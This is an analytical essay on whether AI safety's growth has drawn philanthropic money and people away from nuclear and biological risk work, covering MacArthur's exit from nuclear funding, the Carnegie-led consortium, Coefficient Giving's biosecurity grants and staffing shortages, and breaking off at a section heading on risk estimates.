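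AI can displace funding for other risks even when that funding stays steady. Suppose a foundation raises its budget for catastrophic risks from $100 million to $300 million and spends $30 million on risks other than AI in both years. No group has lost a grant, but if the foundation would have spent a quarter of the increase on other risks without AI, those fields have missed out on $50 million. A list of grants would not show this loss, and even the foundation might not know about it.

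AI could draw resources from other risks by taking up funders' staff time. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't doing more on nuclear risk, Todd suggested that its staff were stretched. Small grants in an unfamiliar field take time that staff could spend on larger grants elsewhere. Todd was guessing about another organisation, and he also leaned towards seeing AI and pandemics as more pressing than nuclear war. So Open Philanthropy might have stayed out of nuclear work even with staff to spare.

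The three conditions also apply to MacArthur's exit from nuclear security, which cost that field far more than SFF's decision cost ALLFED.

### People changing fields

Todd's 2024 account is also the best description of how people moved. He based it on more than 25 conversations around the end of February 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers he didn't name. They described a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some had moved from other work. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that covers many causes, had started an AI policy think tank. Others were newcomers who had joined after AI became prominent.

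This distinction matters because when a software engineer who had never thought about catastrophic risks joins an AI safety group, nuclear and biological work lose nobody. Todd didn't estimate how many people came by each route, but he estimated that at least 60% of effective altruist resources for catastrophic risks were going to AI safety or to problems that follow from AI. He also noted that even people in biosecurity were paying a lot of attention to AI. The 60% figure was his impression, and he didn't compare it with an earlier year, so we can't tell from it how much the balance changed.

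Some people left nuclear work for reasons unrelated to AI. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge guide to nuclear risk, left for biosecurity. Counting everyone who leaves a field as a loss to AI would overstate how many people AI draws away from other risks.

### The change at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours influences which problems people choose to work on before they have a job in any of these fields. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks (80,000 Hours, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). It kept its existing material on other problems online.

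This is better evidence of a shift in attention than Todd's conversations, because an organisation that had long covered many causes announced the change itself and gave AI as the reason. A critical post, *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, noted that roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and that other organisations might have to cover subjects such as nuclear risk and biosecurity. Its main complaint was that 80,000 Hours hadn't consulted or warned anyone before announcing the change.

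On that figure, all other problems share the remaining fifth of the new material. Students can still read the old articles on nuclear war, but these will gradually go out of date, and the group may no longer promote them. The effect on careers is harder to estimate. Some of the people the group now steers towards AI would have chosen it anyway, and others would have gone into ordinary jobs. Only those who would otherwise have worked on another catastrophic risk were displaced, and nobody has counted how many there are.

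80,000 Hours acknowledged that its new focus had drawbacks and might not succeed, and called the decision "taking a bet". It also accepted that some people, whatever their views on AI, would prefer its old approach of covering many causes. A student who wants to work on nuclear policy stands to lose more from the change than one already interested in AI, because fewer groups offer career advice on nuclear work than on AI.

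### What researchers publish

Academic publishing does not so far show AI displacing work on other risks. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, 2025) summarises a review that Jehn and his colleagues published in *Earth System Dynamics*. They collected papers and other documents on global catastrophic and existential risk and grouped them by shared references. The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and AI accounted for about a quarter of them each year.

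That leaves more than 110 documents on other subjects in 2023, more than ten times the whole field's output in 2010. Research on other risks, including the food work that began around 2015, grew alongside research on AI. AI's share of the publications is far smaller than its share of the funding, but the two aren't directly comparable. Many AI safety researchers publish in computer science and never use the term "existential risk", so a review of this kind would miss much of their work. It would also miss much nuclear research. The review found surprisingly little on nuclear war, possibly because that field is older than the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and has its own community.

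Researchers can change subject quickly when a new danger gets attention. The review found that publications dipped in 2020, which it attributed to people turning to work on COVID-19, and then recovered. This is a mildly reassuring precedent for the move to AI, but most of those researchers probably kept their jobs while they studied the pandemic, whereas a researcher whose institute closes may not come back.

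When Jehn posted the summary in July 2025, he wrote that the paper felt like a "requiem" for the field, because every researcher outside AI he had spoken to in the past year or so was worried about the field's future. He asked Open Philanthropy and SFF to consider putting more money into other risks again. He argued that it would be a bad outcome if, in five years, the danger from AI had not materialised and most organisations working on other risks had closed.

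His review can't confirm or refute that fear, because its figures end in 2023, before ALLFED lost most of its funding. Newer figures might not show the damage yet either. ALLFED submitted 16 papers in 2024 and released 16 in 2025, the year it halved its team. Because research takes a long time to publish, many of the 2025 papers must have begun before the cuts, and a fall in output might not appear until 2026 or 2027.

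## Why philanthropic money for nuclear risk shrank

Nuclear policy groups lost far more funding than ALLFED did. Their largest donor left in the early 2020s, just as AI safety budgets began growing quickly. Foundations had already been leaving the field for decades, so AI may not explain the donor's exit, even though the timing makes displacement look plausible.

The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 by 1988 and 25 by 1994. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) takes these counts from Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice-president of the MacArthur Foundation. The counts cover more than nuclear weapons, and they measure foundations rather than dollars, so the money may have fallen more slowly if small donors left first. Competition from AI safety can't have caused this decline, because the field had hardly any donors before 2015.

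The end of the Cold War explains only part of the decline, since 20 foundations had left the field before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Persbo and Seyle suggest several other reasons. Some funders thought arms control had stalled. There was also doubt about whether private grants had achieved much, and Wallerstein noted that many analysts gave them little credit for ending the Cold War. Attention later moved to civil wars and terrorism. Benedict, then a director at the MacArthur Foundation, described donors rethinking their work after the September 11 attacks.

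The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left the field in the 2000s. The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear programme in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett had always meant the programme to be temporary. Many nuclear groups turned to governments for money, but government funding shrank too. The field came to depend on a few foundations and could not easily cope with losing one.

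### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

The MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades when it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. The programme aimed to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts spending on it at $100 million between 2015 and 2020.

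MacArthur planned to pay for policy research and unofficial talks between countries. It hoped that by 2025 this work would strengthen the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons, so that governments could negotiate an agreement on nuclear material by 2030.

It hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to assess progress. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) covered 228 grants to 88 organisations and credited the grantees with some real but limited gains. They had contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to an American decision to fund research on running naval submarines on low-enriched uranium, and had helped to keep diplomatic channels open.

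But the treaties that the plan relied on were collapsing. The United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and from two agreements with Russia, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on observation flights. Gienapp and colleagues saw no clear path to the 2025 goal unless both the political situation and MacArthur's strategy changed, and they found no evidence of a path to the 2030 agreement. They couldn't tell how much of the problem came from world events, the plan's logic or their own data.

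The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding work on nuclear risk, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, and announced the decision in February 2021. It then spent a final $30 million, partly to bring new people into the field and to support research that challenged the theory of nuclear deterrence. The grants ended in 2023.

### How much the field lost

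The usual summary is that annual philanthropy for nuclear risk fell from about $50 million to about $30 million, but the estimates behind it vary. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put the yearly total at about $47 million, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy cited two other estimates when it announced its nuclear programme in 2022, and MacArthur's share was larger in both.

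| Basis of the estimate | Total | MacArthur's part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, recent yearly average | $47 million | $15 million | $32 million |
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | $28 million | $24 million |
| ORS Impact | $81 million | $36 million | $45 million |

MacArthur averaged less than $20 million a year over the whole Big Bet, so the two larger figures for its giving probably reflect periods when it awarded several multi-year grants together. Toma's average is the better estimate of what the field lost each year. The totals are also uncertain, partly because the funders' database includes some government money. One of the largest entries under "nuclear issues" was a US government agency's payment for storing spent reactor fuel.

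Funding may have fallen partly because an unusually generous period ended. Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an older review, estimated that the major American foundations gave about $30 million a year in total. If that figure is comparable with Toma's, MacArthur's exit returned funding to roughly its earlier level, without adjusting for inflation. The review also noted that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had a budget of $17–18 million, got most of its money from other sources, so foundation totals leave out much private giving.

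The loss hit some groups much harder than others. MacArthur supplied $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million annual budget, and Toma found that the foundation also supported some groups with few other major funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, laid off most of its staff in July 2023, as one of its leaders wrote in The Nation. By contrast, the Nuclear Threat Initiative ran a deficit of more than $5 million in 2022 but still had net assets of $79 million.

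### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur's official reason was that the programme could not reach its goals in time. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they saw no "line of sight" to those goals within the Big Bet's timeframe.

Grantees thought this explained too little. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board had not adjusted its goals and put the money into nuclear work that was going better. Gienapp and colleagues had described several such opportunities, including supporting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, disposing of Japan's plutonium and making rules for new types of reactor. They wrote their evaluation to help MacArthur improve its strategy and did not recommend leaving the field.

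Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, blamed new leadership and changing fashions in grantmaking. He was a veteran arms control scholar at the Stimson Center, which MacArthur had funded. He thought MacArthur had set the field a test it was bound to fail, since the problem of weapons material could not be solved in a few years. He saw each year without a nuclear war as a success that took steady work to sustain. He expected the next big bet to be on ending homelessness.

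According to Joan Rohlfing, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation's new president was reviewing its priorities, its board knew less about nuclear weapons than it once had, and the head of its nuclear programme had just left for another foundation. By mid-2020, she said, nobody senior was left to argue for the nuclear work, and MacArthur chose to concentrate on climate and social justice instead.

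Krepon and Rohlfing both led organisations that had relied on MacArthur, so they had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't reflect badly on the field's results. Later events also count against part of Rohlfing's account. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the foundation ended all its Big Bets, including the one on climate. MacArthur ended its nuclear work first, about 19 months before it publicly announced the wider wind-down, but it did not single that work out.

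A few outside experts thought MacArthur was right to leave the nuclear field because it had spent a great deal for too little effect. They argued that its departure might make room for new ideas. The evaluation offers limited support for this view because it covered only MacArthur's plan for weapons material.

The poor prospects for an agreement on uranium and plutonium explain well why MacArthur ended its programme on those materials, but not why it ended all its nuclear grants, including those that were going well. The change of leadership and the policy of time-limited programmes explain that better.

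AI safety did not cause the loss of MacArthur's funding, which was the largest single loss in nuclear philanthropy. None of these accounts mentions AI, and there is no sign that the money went to AI safety. MacArthur had paid for some research on AI in nuclear systems, but it was never a significant funder of AI safety.

### The replacement that FTX was going to fund

AI may have played a part in what happened next. Longview started its nuclear programme because MacArthur was leaving. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade, and began by giving $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington group, mainly to promote policies that make a conflict less likely to turn nuclear. The programme had no fixed budget, but Longview expected to be able to give about $10 million a year if it found enough good projects.

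In June 2022 Toma therefore expected a fairly small funding gap of about $5 million a year. MacArthur's final grants would keep total funding roughly steady until 2023, and after that Longview would replace two-thirds of what MacArthur had been giving.

Longview was counting on the FTX Future Fund to fund its nuclear grantmaking. Founders Pledge found from archived web pages that the Future Fund had made one of its largest grants partly to support nuclear grantmaking, and planned to give more for work on global catastrophes and conflict between great powers. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Longview's nuclear team had about $500,000 to give away in 2023, a twentieth of what it had hoped for.

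| Yearly philanthropy for nuclear risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Before MacArthur left | $47 million |
| Planned, with $10 million from Longview | $42 million |
| After FTX collapsed, with $0.5 million from Longview | $32.5 million |

FTX's plan to fund nuclear risk work is evidence against the idea that AI safety simply drew money away from nuclear risk. The Future Fund was also a large donor to AI safety, and its founders' interest in catastrophic risk was about to bring new money to both fields. The nuclear plan failed because FTX went bankrupt, and AI safety groups lost money for the same reason.

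Open Philanthropy could have funded Longview's plan. Instead, it began requiring more expected good per dollar before making a grant, and concentrated its work on catastrophic risks on AI safety and biosecurity. This is where AI most plausibly cost nuclear groups money.

Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, but it had not caused it either, since it had no large nuclear programme to cut to pay for AI. It had studied nuclear policy years earlier, when its AI grants were much smaller, and had not made it a priority then either. Counting the missing $10 million as displacement would require evidence that Open Philanthropy would have replaced it if AI had seemed less urgent. It might instead have spent the money on biosecurity or global health, or saved it.

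Scarcity has become a weaker explanation for the missing $10 million, which equalled about 14% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2022 but less than 3% by 2025. A funder that can easily afford a programme but doesn't fund it probably thinks the grants would do less good than its other options, or doesn't want to spend staff time on them. Whether it is right depends on how funding should be balanced between risks. Even an advocate who urged smaller donors to give Longview's team $3 million a year did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake.

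### The Carnegie-led consortium

Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the field's largest foundation donor, has given about $180 million for nuclear work since 1983, less than a third of what MacArthur gave. In April 2025 it set up a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) lists initial funding of up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years.

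Carnegie runs the consortium and passes each application to all the members, who decide separately what to fund and can match one another's grants. New donors can enter the field more easily because they can see what experienced funders think of a proposal and still control their own money. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, hope that members will also learn from one another which kinds of project work best.

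The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first round of grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which shared $5.44 million. That was a small part of the more than $68 million in proposals that Longview called promising. Those proposals are a better sign of unmet need than the number of applications, because an open call attracts many weak ones.

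The winning projects included a plan for keeping crisis channels open between nuclear rivals such as India and Pakistan, a model of the effects of nuclear war, and a study of whether deterrence can be restored after a nuclear weapon is used. Three projects on nuclear weapons in space received a quarter of the money. One project used AI to simulate how a crisis escalates, but none was mainly about making AI safe, so the consortium has not become just another source of AI safety money.

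AI may have drawn some money into nuclear work. Carnegie invited donors interested in new technologies to join, and Longview's nuclear fund gives particular attention to how AI affects deterrence. The fund also supports research on arms control, unofficial talks between rival powers and training for future officials. It will consider proposals on ending a nuclear war and on helping civilisation survive one, the subjects that other nuclear donors have most neglected.

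Overlapping announcements can make the recovery look larger than it was. On the day the consortium published its awards, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants, including eight contributions to consortium projects worth about $3 million. The combined funding was therefore about $10.7 million, though the two announced totals add up to $13.7 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) covers a separate set of awards from the previous October, which brings the total over those four months to about $13.9 million.

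Some of this money is not new, since Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge already funded nuclear work. If the consortium's initial $10.2 million lasts two years, it would replace about a third of MacArthur's annual giving, even if all of it were new. No reliable total exists for the whole field since 2021, but about $30 million a year remains a reasonable estimate.

The new grants are also more restricted. MacArthur gave the Arms Control Association general support, which it could spend on salaries, rent or an unexpected crisis, whereas the consortium funds particular projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) limits overheads to 15% and gives low priority to general training and public campaigns that have no clear route to reducing risk. These rules are sensible for choosing projects, but they do less to keep experienced people employed between projects.

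The second call offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million and closed on 29 May 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, had joined the consortium by then. Carnegie expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter, and the members had published no awards by early December.

### Whether government money counts

Governments spend far more on nuclear weapons than foundations do, and people disagree about how much of that spending makes war less likely. 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spends $10 billion a year or more on preventing nuclear war. It lowered the figure to $1–10 billion to adjust for quality, because much of the money protects only one country or goes to nonproliferation work unrelated to the largest wars.

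Ruhl thought even the reduced figure was misleading. He suspected that it included spending on reactor safety and perhaps on the upkeep of nuclear weapons, which have little to do with preventing war. He compared this to adding up spending on AI ethics and on making AI more capable, and concluding that AI safety has plenty of money. He suggested adding up the budgets of the relevant government offices instead, and expected a much lower total. The US State Department's arms control bureau, for example, had a budget of only $31.2 million in 2013.

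A critic replied that most of the spending Ruhl wanted to exclude is relevant to nuclear war, because more nuclear-armed countries make a war more likely, bombs require uranium or plutonium, and faulty systems can cause accidents. The critic also objected to discounting government money for being less effective, since donors use neglectedness to estimate how effective money will be in the first place.

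The answer changes how much MacArthur's departure matters to a new donor. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. The critic averaged the range of $1–10 billion to $4.04 billion, which is the table's figure for total spending before MacArthur left.

| What counts as spending on nuclear risk | Before the exit | After the exit | Rise in the value of the next dollar |
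|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $47 million | $32 million | 47% |
| Philanthropy and the arms control bureau | $78 million | $63 million | 24% |
| The average from 80,000 Hours' range | $4,040 million | $4,025 million | 0.4% |

MacArthur's exit hardly changed the case for giving to nuclear work on the broadest count of funding, but made the next dollar nearly 50% more valuable on the narrowest. As the critic says, a large fall in philanthropy need not mean a large rise in the value of a grant. But the $4 billion average is calculated as if all the money were interchangeable, and much of it isn't.

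Toma compared nuclear philanthropy with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear weapons. Governments buy these weapons to protect their own countries, and some purchases may make a global catastrophe more likely. This spending should not count as money already devoted to reducing the risk, though it may belong in the estimate of how large the risk is.

How much of the remaining government spending should count depends on what a donor wants to fund. A foundation that offered to guard plutonium stores would be adding a little to work governments already pay for, so state spending should count almost in full. Governments are much less likely to pay someone to lobby against their own weapons plans, and unofficial talks are most useful when official diplomacy has broken down. For a donor considering lobbying or unofficial talks, $32 million is much closer to the right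 figure than $4 billion.

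## What AI has done to money and staff for biological risk

AI safety could take money from biosecurity, the work of preventing and surviving dangerous outbreaks, more easily than from nuclear policy. Coefficient Giving is the main philanthropic funder of both AI safety and work on catastrophic biological risk, and one person has led its grantmaking in both areas since early 2025. MacArthur, by contrast, had no AI safety programme competing with its nuclear grants.

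### Biosecurity grants grew with AI grants

Biosecurity has gained money during the AI boom. Coefficient Giving's totals for biosecurity and AI risk have grown at similar rates since 2024.

| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity money per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | 18 cents |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 19 cents |
| 2026 | more than $150 million in about eight months | more than $1 billion expected for the year | about 15 cents so far |

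The last row compares eight months of biosecurity grants with a full year of AI grants, so the final ratio should be higher. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace, they will total about $225 million for the year, or 22 cents for every dollar of AI grants. Coefficient Giving said in a call for proposals that closed in May 2026 that it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity during the year, and it has already done so.

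Biosecurity's share of Coefficient Giving's total giving also rose, from roughly 4.5% in 2024 to 6.5% in 2025. The totals used to calculate these shares come from the chief executive's letter for 2025, which reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion that year, an increase of more than 50%.

The data for 2022 and 2023 are much poorer. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* shows level funding for risks other than AI, so a collapse in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants is unlikely. But a dip in those grants could easily go unnoticed in a quick tally of several causes, and some of the growth since 2024 may be a recovery. The tally also missed the doubling in 2025, probably because its data for that year were incomplete. The field as a whole may well have lost money in 2023 for a reason unrelated to AI, because the FTX Future Fund, another biosecurity donor, had collapsed.

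Other philanthropic sources are small compared with Coefficient. Biosecurity received about 7% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological weapons, spent $4.85 million on its biological programmes in 2025, or 21% of its budget (*2025 Impact Report*, 2026). Coefficient is one of its donors, so adding that sum to Coefficient's grants would count some money twice.

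### How much of the growth AI caused

In its call for proposals, Coefficient gave AI as a reason to spend more and to spend faster. It expected AI to make biological weapons easier to build, and thought advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. It also named mirror bacteria as a danger that doesn't depend on AI. These hypothetical microbes, which well-meaning scientists might create, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

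Some of the increase would probably have come without AI. Good Ventures wants to give money away faster, and Coefficient is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. If Coefficient's biosecurity funding had grown by 50% in 2025, as its total giving did, it would have reached $45 million. It reached $65 million, and AI probably explains a good part of the difference.

Spending on AI safety may still have reduced funding for biosecurity. The chief executive's letter says nearly every fund has a higher budget in 2026, but he or she also acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds. If Coefficient had no AI programme and had given biosecurity a tenth of what it spent on AI in 2025, biosecurity would have received another $35 million, an increase of more than half. Going without that money would be a real loss if the field had enough people to spend it well, but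 its own recruiters doubt that it does.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's nonprofit owner has promised the largest new sums, but nobody outside it can yet say how much will go to biological defence. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", covering biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has not said it will split the money evenly among these four areas, but an even split would give biology about $32 million, half of what Coefficient spent on biosecurity in 2025.

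Larger figures are even less informative about biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, as a step towards spending $25 billion on curing diseases and AI resilience. Its first $100 million for life sciences went towards diseases such as Alzheimer's, and most medical research of this kind would do little in a pandemic.

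OpenAI itself announced Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as help for trusted developers building defences against pandemics. The Miami Herald reported that vetted developers and government partners get free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs medical treatments.

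Free access helps a group that would otherwise have paid for a model, but the group can't use it to pay salaries or buy masks. It also gives OpenAI new users for a model the company is trying to establish. AI companies could soon become major biosecurity donors, but almost all the cash known to have reached the field came from Coefficient and other philanthropists.

### Most of the new plans are not about AI

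Some biosecurity work deals directly with AI, such as testing whether a model will help someone make a virus. Screening DNA orders is partly about AI, because chatbots make it more urgent, but it also stops dangerous orders from customers who had no help from a chatbot. Masks, clean air, disease detection and support for the biological weapons treaty would be useful even without AI.

Coefficient's plan falls mostly in this last group. It has four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, changes to buildings that stop germs spreading, systems that can detect an unknown pathogen, and medical treatments that are quick to produce. Zaremba's priorities for the OpenAI Foundation are similar and include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Fear of AI is therefore raising money for defences that would also work against a natural pandemic.

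The public grant list in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives some examples:

- $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on American policy
- $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in genetic material
- about $755,000 to the University of Pretoria for a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air in occupied rooms

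The same list puts a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", although the grant is for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Budget categories can therefore make AI's share of funding look larger than it is. The OpenAI Foundation's spending on masks and air filters will have the same effect if analysts count all its resilience grants as AI safety.

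Neither Coefficient nor the OpenAI Foundation publishes a yearly split between biosecurity work that involves AI and work that doesn't. Both kinds have probably grown. Coefficient's biosecurity grants increased fivefold under a plan built around physical defences, so model testing is unlikely to explain all of the growth. But AI accounts for more of the new institutions and training programmes.

NTI has expanded its work on AI and its other work on biological risk at the same time. In 2025 it launched an international forum on AI and biology, after an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which officials responded to an imaginary virus that extremists had engineered with AI. The same year it proposed ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, brought together large research funders to agree on safety standards, and took American experts to China for the first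 in-person meeting since 2018 of its unofficial biosecurity dialogue with Chinese experts. They discussed AI, DNA synthesis and mirror life. NTI's treaty work now uses AI too, in a pilot project that searches public information for signs of secret weapons programmes.

### Government cuts had other causes

Public money for pandemic preparedness, by contrast, has fallen. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Scientists disputed his argument, which had nothing to do with AI.

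The Trump administration also dismantled USAID, which had paid for disease surveillance abroad, as part of wider cuts to foreign aid. Britain decided to cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and said it would use the savings for defence. This is a clear case of moving money from one kind of security to another, but the money was meant for the military rather than for AI risk.

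These cuts are far too large for philanthropists to replace. The mRNA projects alone were worth nearly eight times what Coefficient gave to biosecurity in 2025. A vaccine programme also does different work from a small group designing better masks, so growth in private grants does not mean the world is better prepared overall.

### Tyler John's case for moving people to biology

The philosopher Tyler John has argued that the main resource AI takes from biosecurity is people. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, he suspected that too many people working on catastrophic risks had moved into making AI reliable and keeping it aligned with human goals. He said that AI jobs had higher status and were better for later careers. He later added that they paid much more and that AI was "really cool", and admitted that these attractions had influenced his own choices.

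John thinks that AI has made biological attacks easier and that safeguards on models will not hold. Users soon find ways around the restrictions on new models. He also expects freely available models, whose safeguards anyone can strip for less than $50, to stay only a few months behind the best ones. He therefore considers two popular kinds of biosecurity work unpromising, namely controlling access to dangerous capabilities and testing models. He expects testing to be useful mostly for frightening politicians, and would rather people built physical defences.

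John says a plan for this already exists. The biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed delaying the worst pandemics, detecting them early and defending against them. John thinks delay has basically failed and detection has gone fairly well, so defence is now the urgent part. Essential workers need good masks, food must keep moving during a pandemic, and buildings need far-UVC lamps or other ways to clean the air.

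Leading people in the field told John that funding was also available, but that they lacked entrepreneurial people who could run a big project without supervision. These people didn't need to know any biology. John recommended that the next three to five such people who were undecided between biological risk and AI safety choose biological risk, partly because he thought AI safety had a greater shortage of specialised skills such as machine learning and diplomacy.

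Others have since described the same shortage. In July, *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* (sharmaayushmaan, 2026) cited an estimate that about 160 people worked full-time on the biological risks that could threaten humanity's survival, and called people the main constraint. Scharfman and Strahle wrote in October that measures to reduce the danger existed but the teams to carry them out did not. All of these writers recruit people into biosecurity, so they have reason to emphasise the vacancies, but the spending figures support them. Coefficient's grants in the first eight months of 2026 came to more than $900,000 for each of those 160 people. Some of that money pays for equipment, laboratory work and people outside the count, but the 2024 grants would have come to less than $200,000 each for the same number of people.

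John's claim that people moved because of AI is harder to support. He called it a suspicion and didn't count how many had moved. When a reader suggested that fear of spreading dangerous information had kept the field from recruiting, John agreed that poor recruitment and training, which would have been a problem even without AI, were probably the biggest cause.

He may also have been wrong that AI safety needs generalists less. Several of the people Benjamin Todd interviewed for *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* said that a shortage of people who could get things done was still a big bottleneck. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety organisations. BlueDot Impact is trying out a fellowship to find similar people for biosecurity. The two fields now compete directly for founders, and AI safety has much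 more money to offer them.

But a few founders would make more difference to biosecurity than to AI safety. If five people each started an organisation with ten staff, they would add 50 jobs to a field of about 160, an increase of nearly a third. Losing those five people would have little effect on AI safety.

### Why there are so few junior jobs

People looking for a first job in biosecurity say the field has too many applicants. Some have heard of 50 or more qualified candidates for a single technical post, though this is hearsay. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity posts in 2025, of which 44 were entry-level and another 69 were for people with one to four years of experience.

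Junior jobs make up about two-fifths of the total. Many are harder to get than their labels suggest, because employers also accept older candidates or ask for a master's degree or doctorate. Two of the best-known training schemes, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship and the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, expect applicants to have a graduate degree or be studying for a doctorate, though the Emerging Leaders fellowship also accepts several years of work instead.

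The shortage of founders helps cause the shortage of junior jobs. Suppose donors would fund ten mask and air-cleaning projects, each employing four recent graduates, but can find only two people able to lead such a project. Eight projects never start, and 32 jobs for graduates are never created. Most of those graduates could not start a project themselves, because they have never managed a budget or dealt with a factory.

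The existing organisations are mostly small and short of time, and new graduates need supervision, whereas a former congressional aide can be useful in the first week. Sharmaayushmaan, who has launched research programmes for beginners, found that a shortage of mentors was the biggest constraint on all of them. Secrecy also makes training harder. One biosecurity researcher complained in reply that much of the field's knowledge was in private documents and chat groups, where newcomers could not learn from it.

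AI safety also turns away many applicants. MATS, its best-known training programme, admits only 4–7%. But the field has had years to build such programmes. Coefficient first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100, and MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. AI safety still has much more money for training than biosecurity does. Kairos, which runs programmes for people entering AI safety, says it has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years, more than three-quarters of what Coefficient spent on all of biosecurity in 2025.

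Biosecurity has begun to catch up. Pivotal, a research organisation, has started a fellowship in biological defence, and Coefficient and BlueDot offer grants to people changing careers. Several other new fellowships focus on the overlap between AI and biology. They admit beginners whom the older schemes would have rejected, but may steer these beginners towards testing and safeguarding models, the work John thought least likely to succeed.

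Keeping people in the field may be as hard as recruiting them. One newcomer who replied to sharmaayushmaan had just finished a year-long project on screening customers who order DNA. Experts often call this a priority, but the newcomer found at most a handful of people who made it their top priority. Although the year had gone well and important people had been eager to help, the newcomer was thinking of leaving to help charities use AI, which seemed even more neglected.

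## Whether the next dollar does more in AI or elsewhere

The best use of a donor's next dollar depends partly on how dangerous each risk is, as well as on where money and staff have already gone. Several people have published estimates of the danger. In 2025, AI safety received about 20 times as much philanthropic money as work on nuclear risk. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI would have to be more than about 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war for the next dollar to do more good in AI safety.

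In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. On these estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, and the next dollar does five times as much good in AI safety as in reducing nuclear risk.

McAleese points out that Ord's 1 in 10 already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, and that the risk would be far higher without one. The lower number is the right one for judging the next dollar, because a new donor can only reduce the risk that remains after everyone else's work.

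### Separate odds for extinction and mass death

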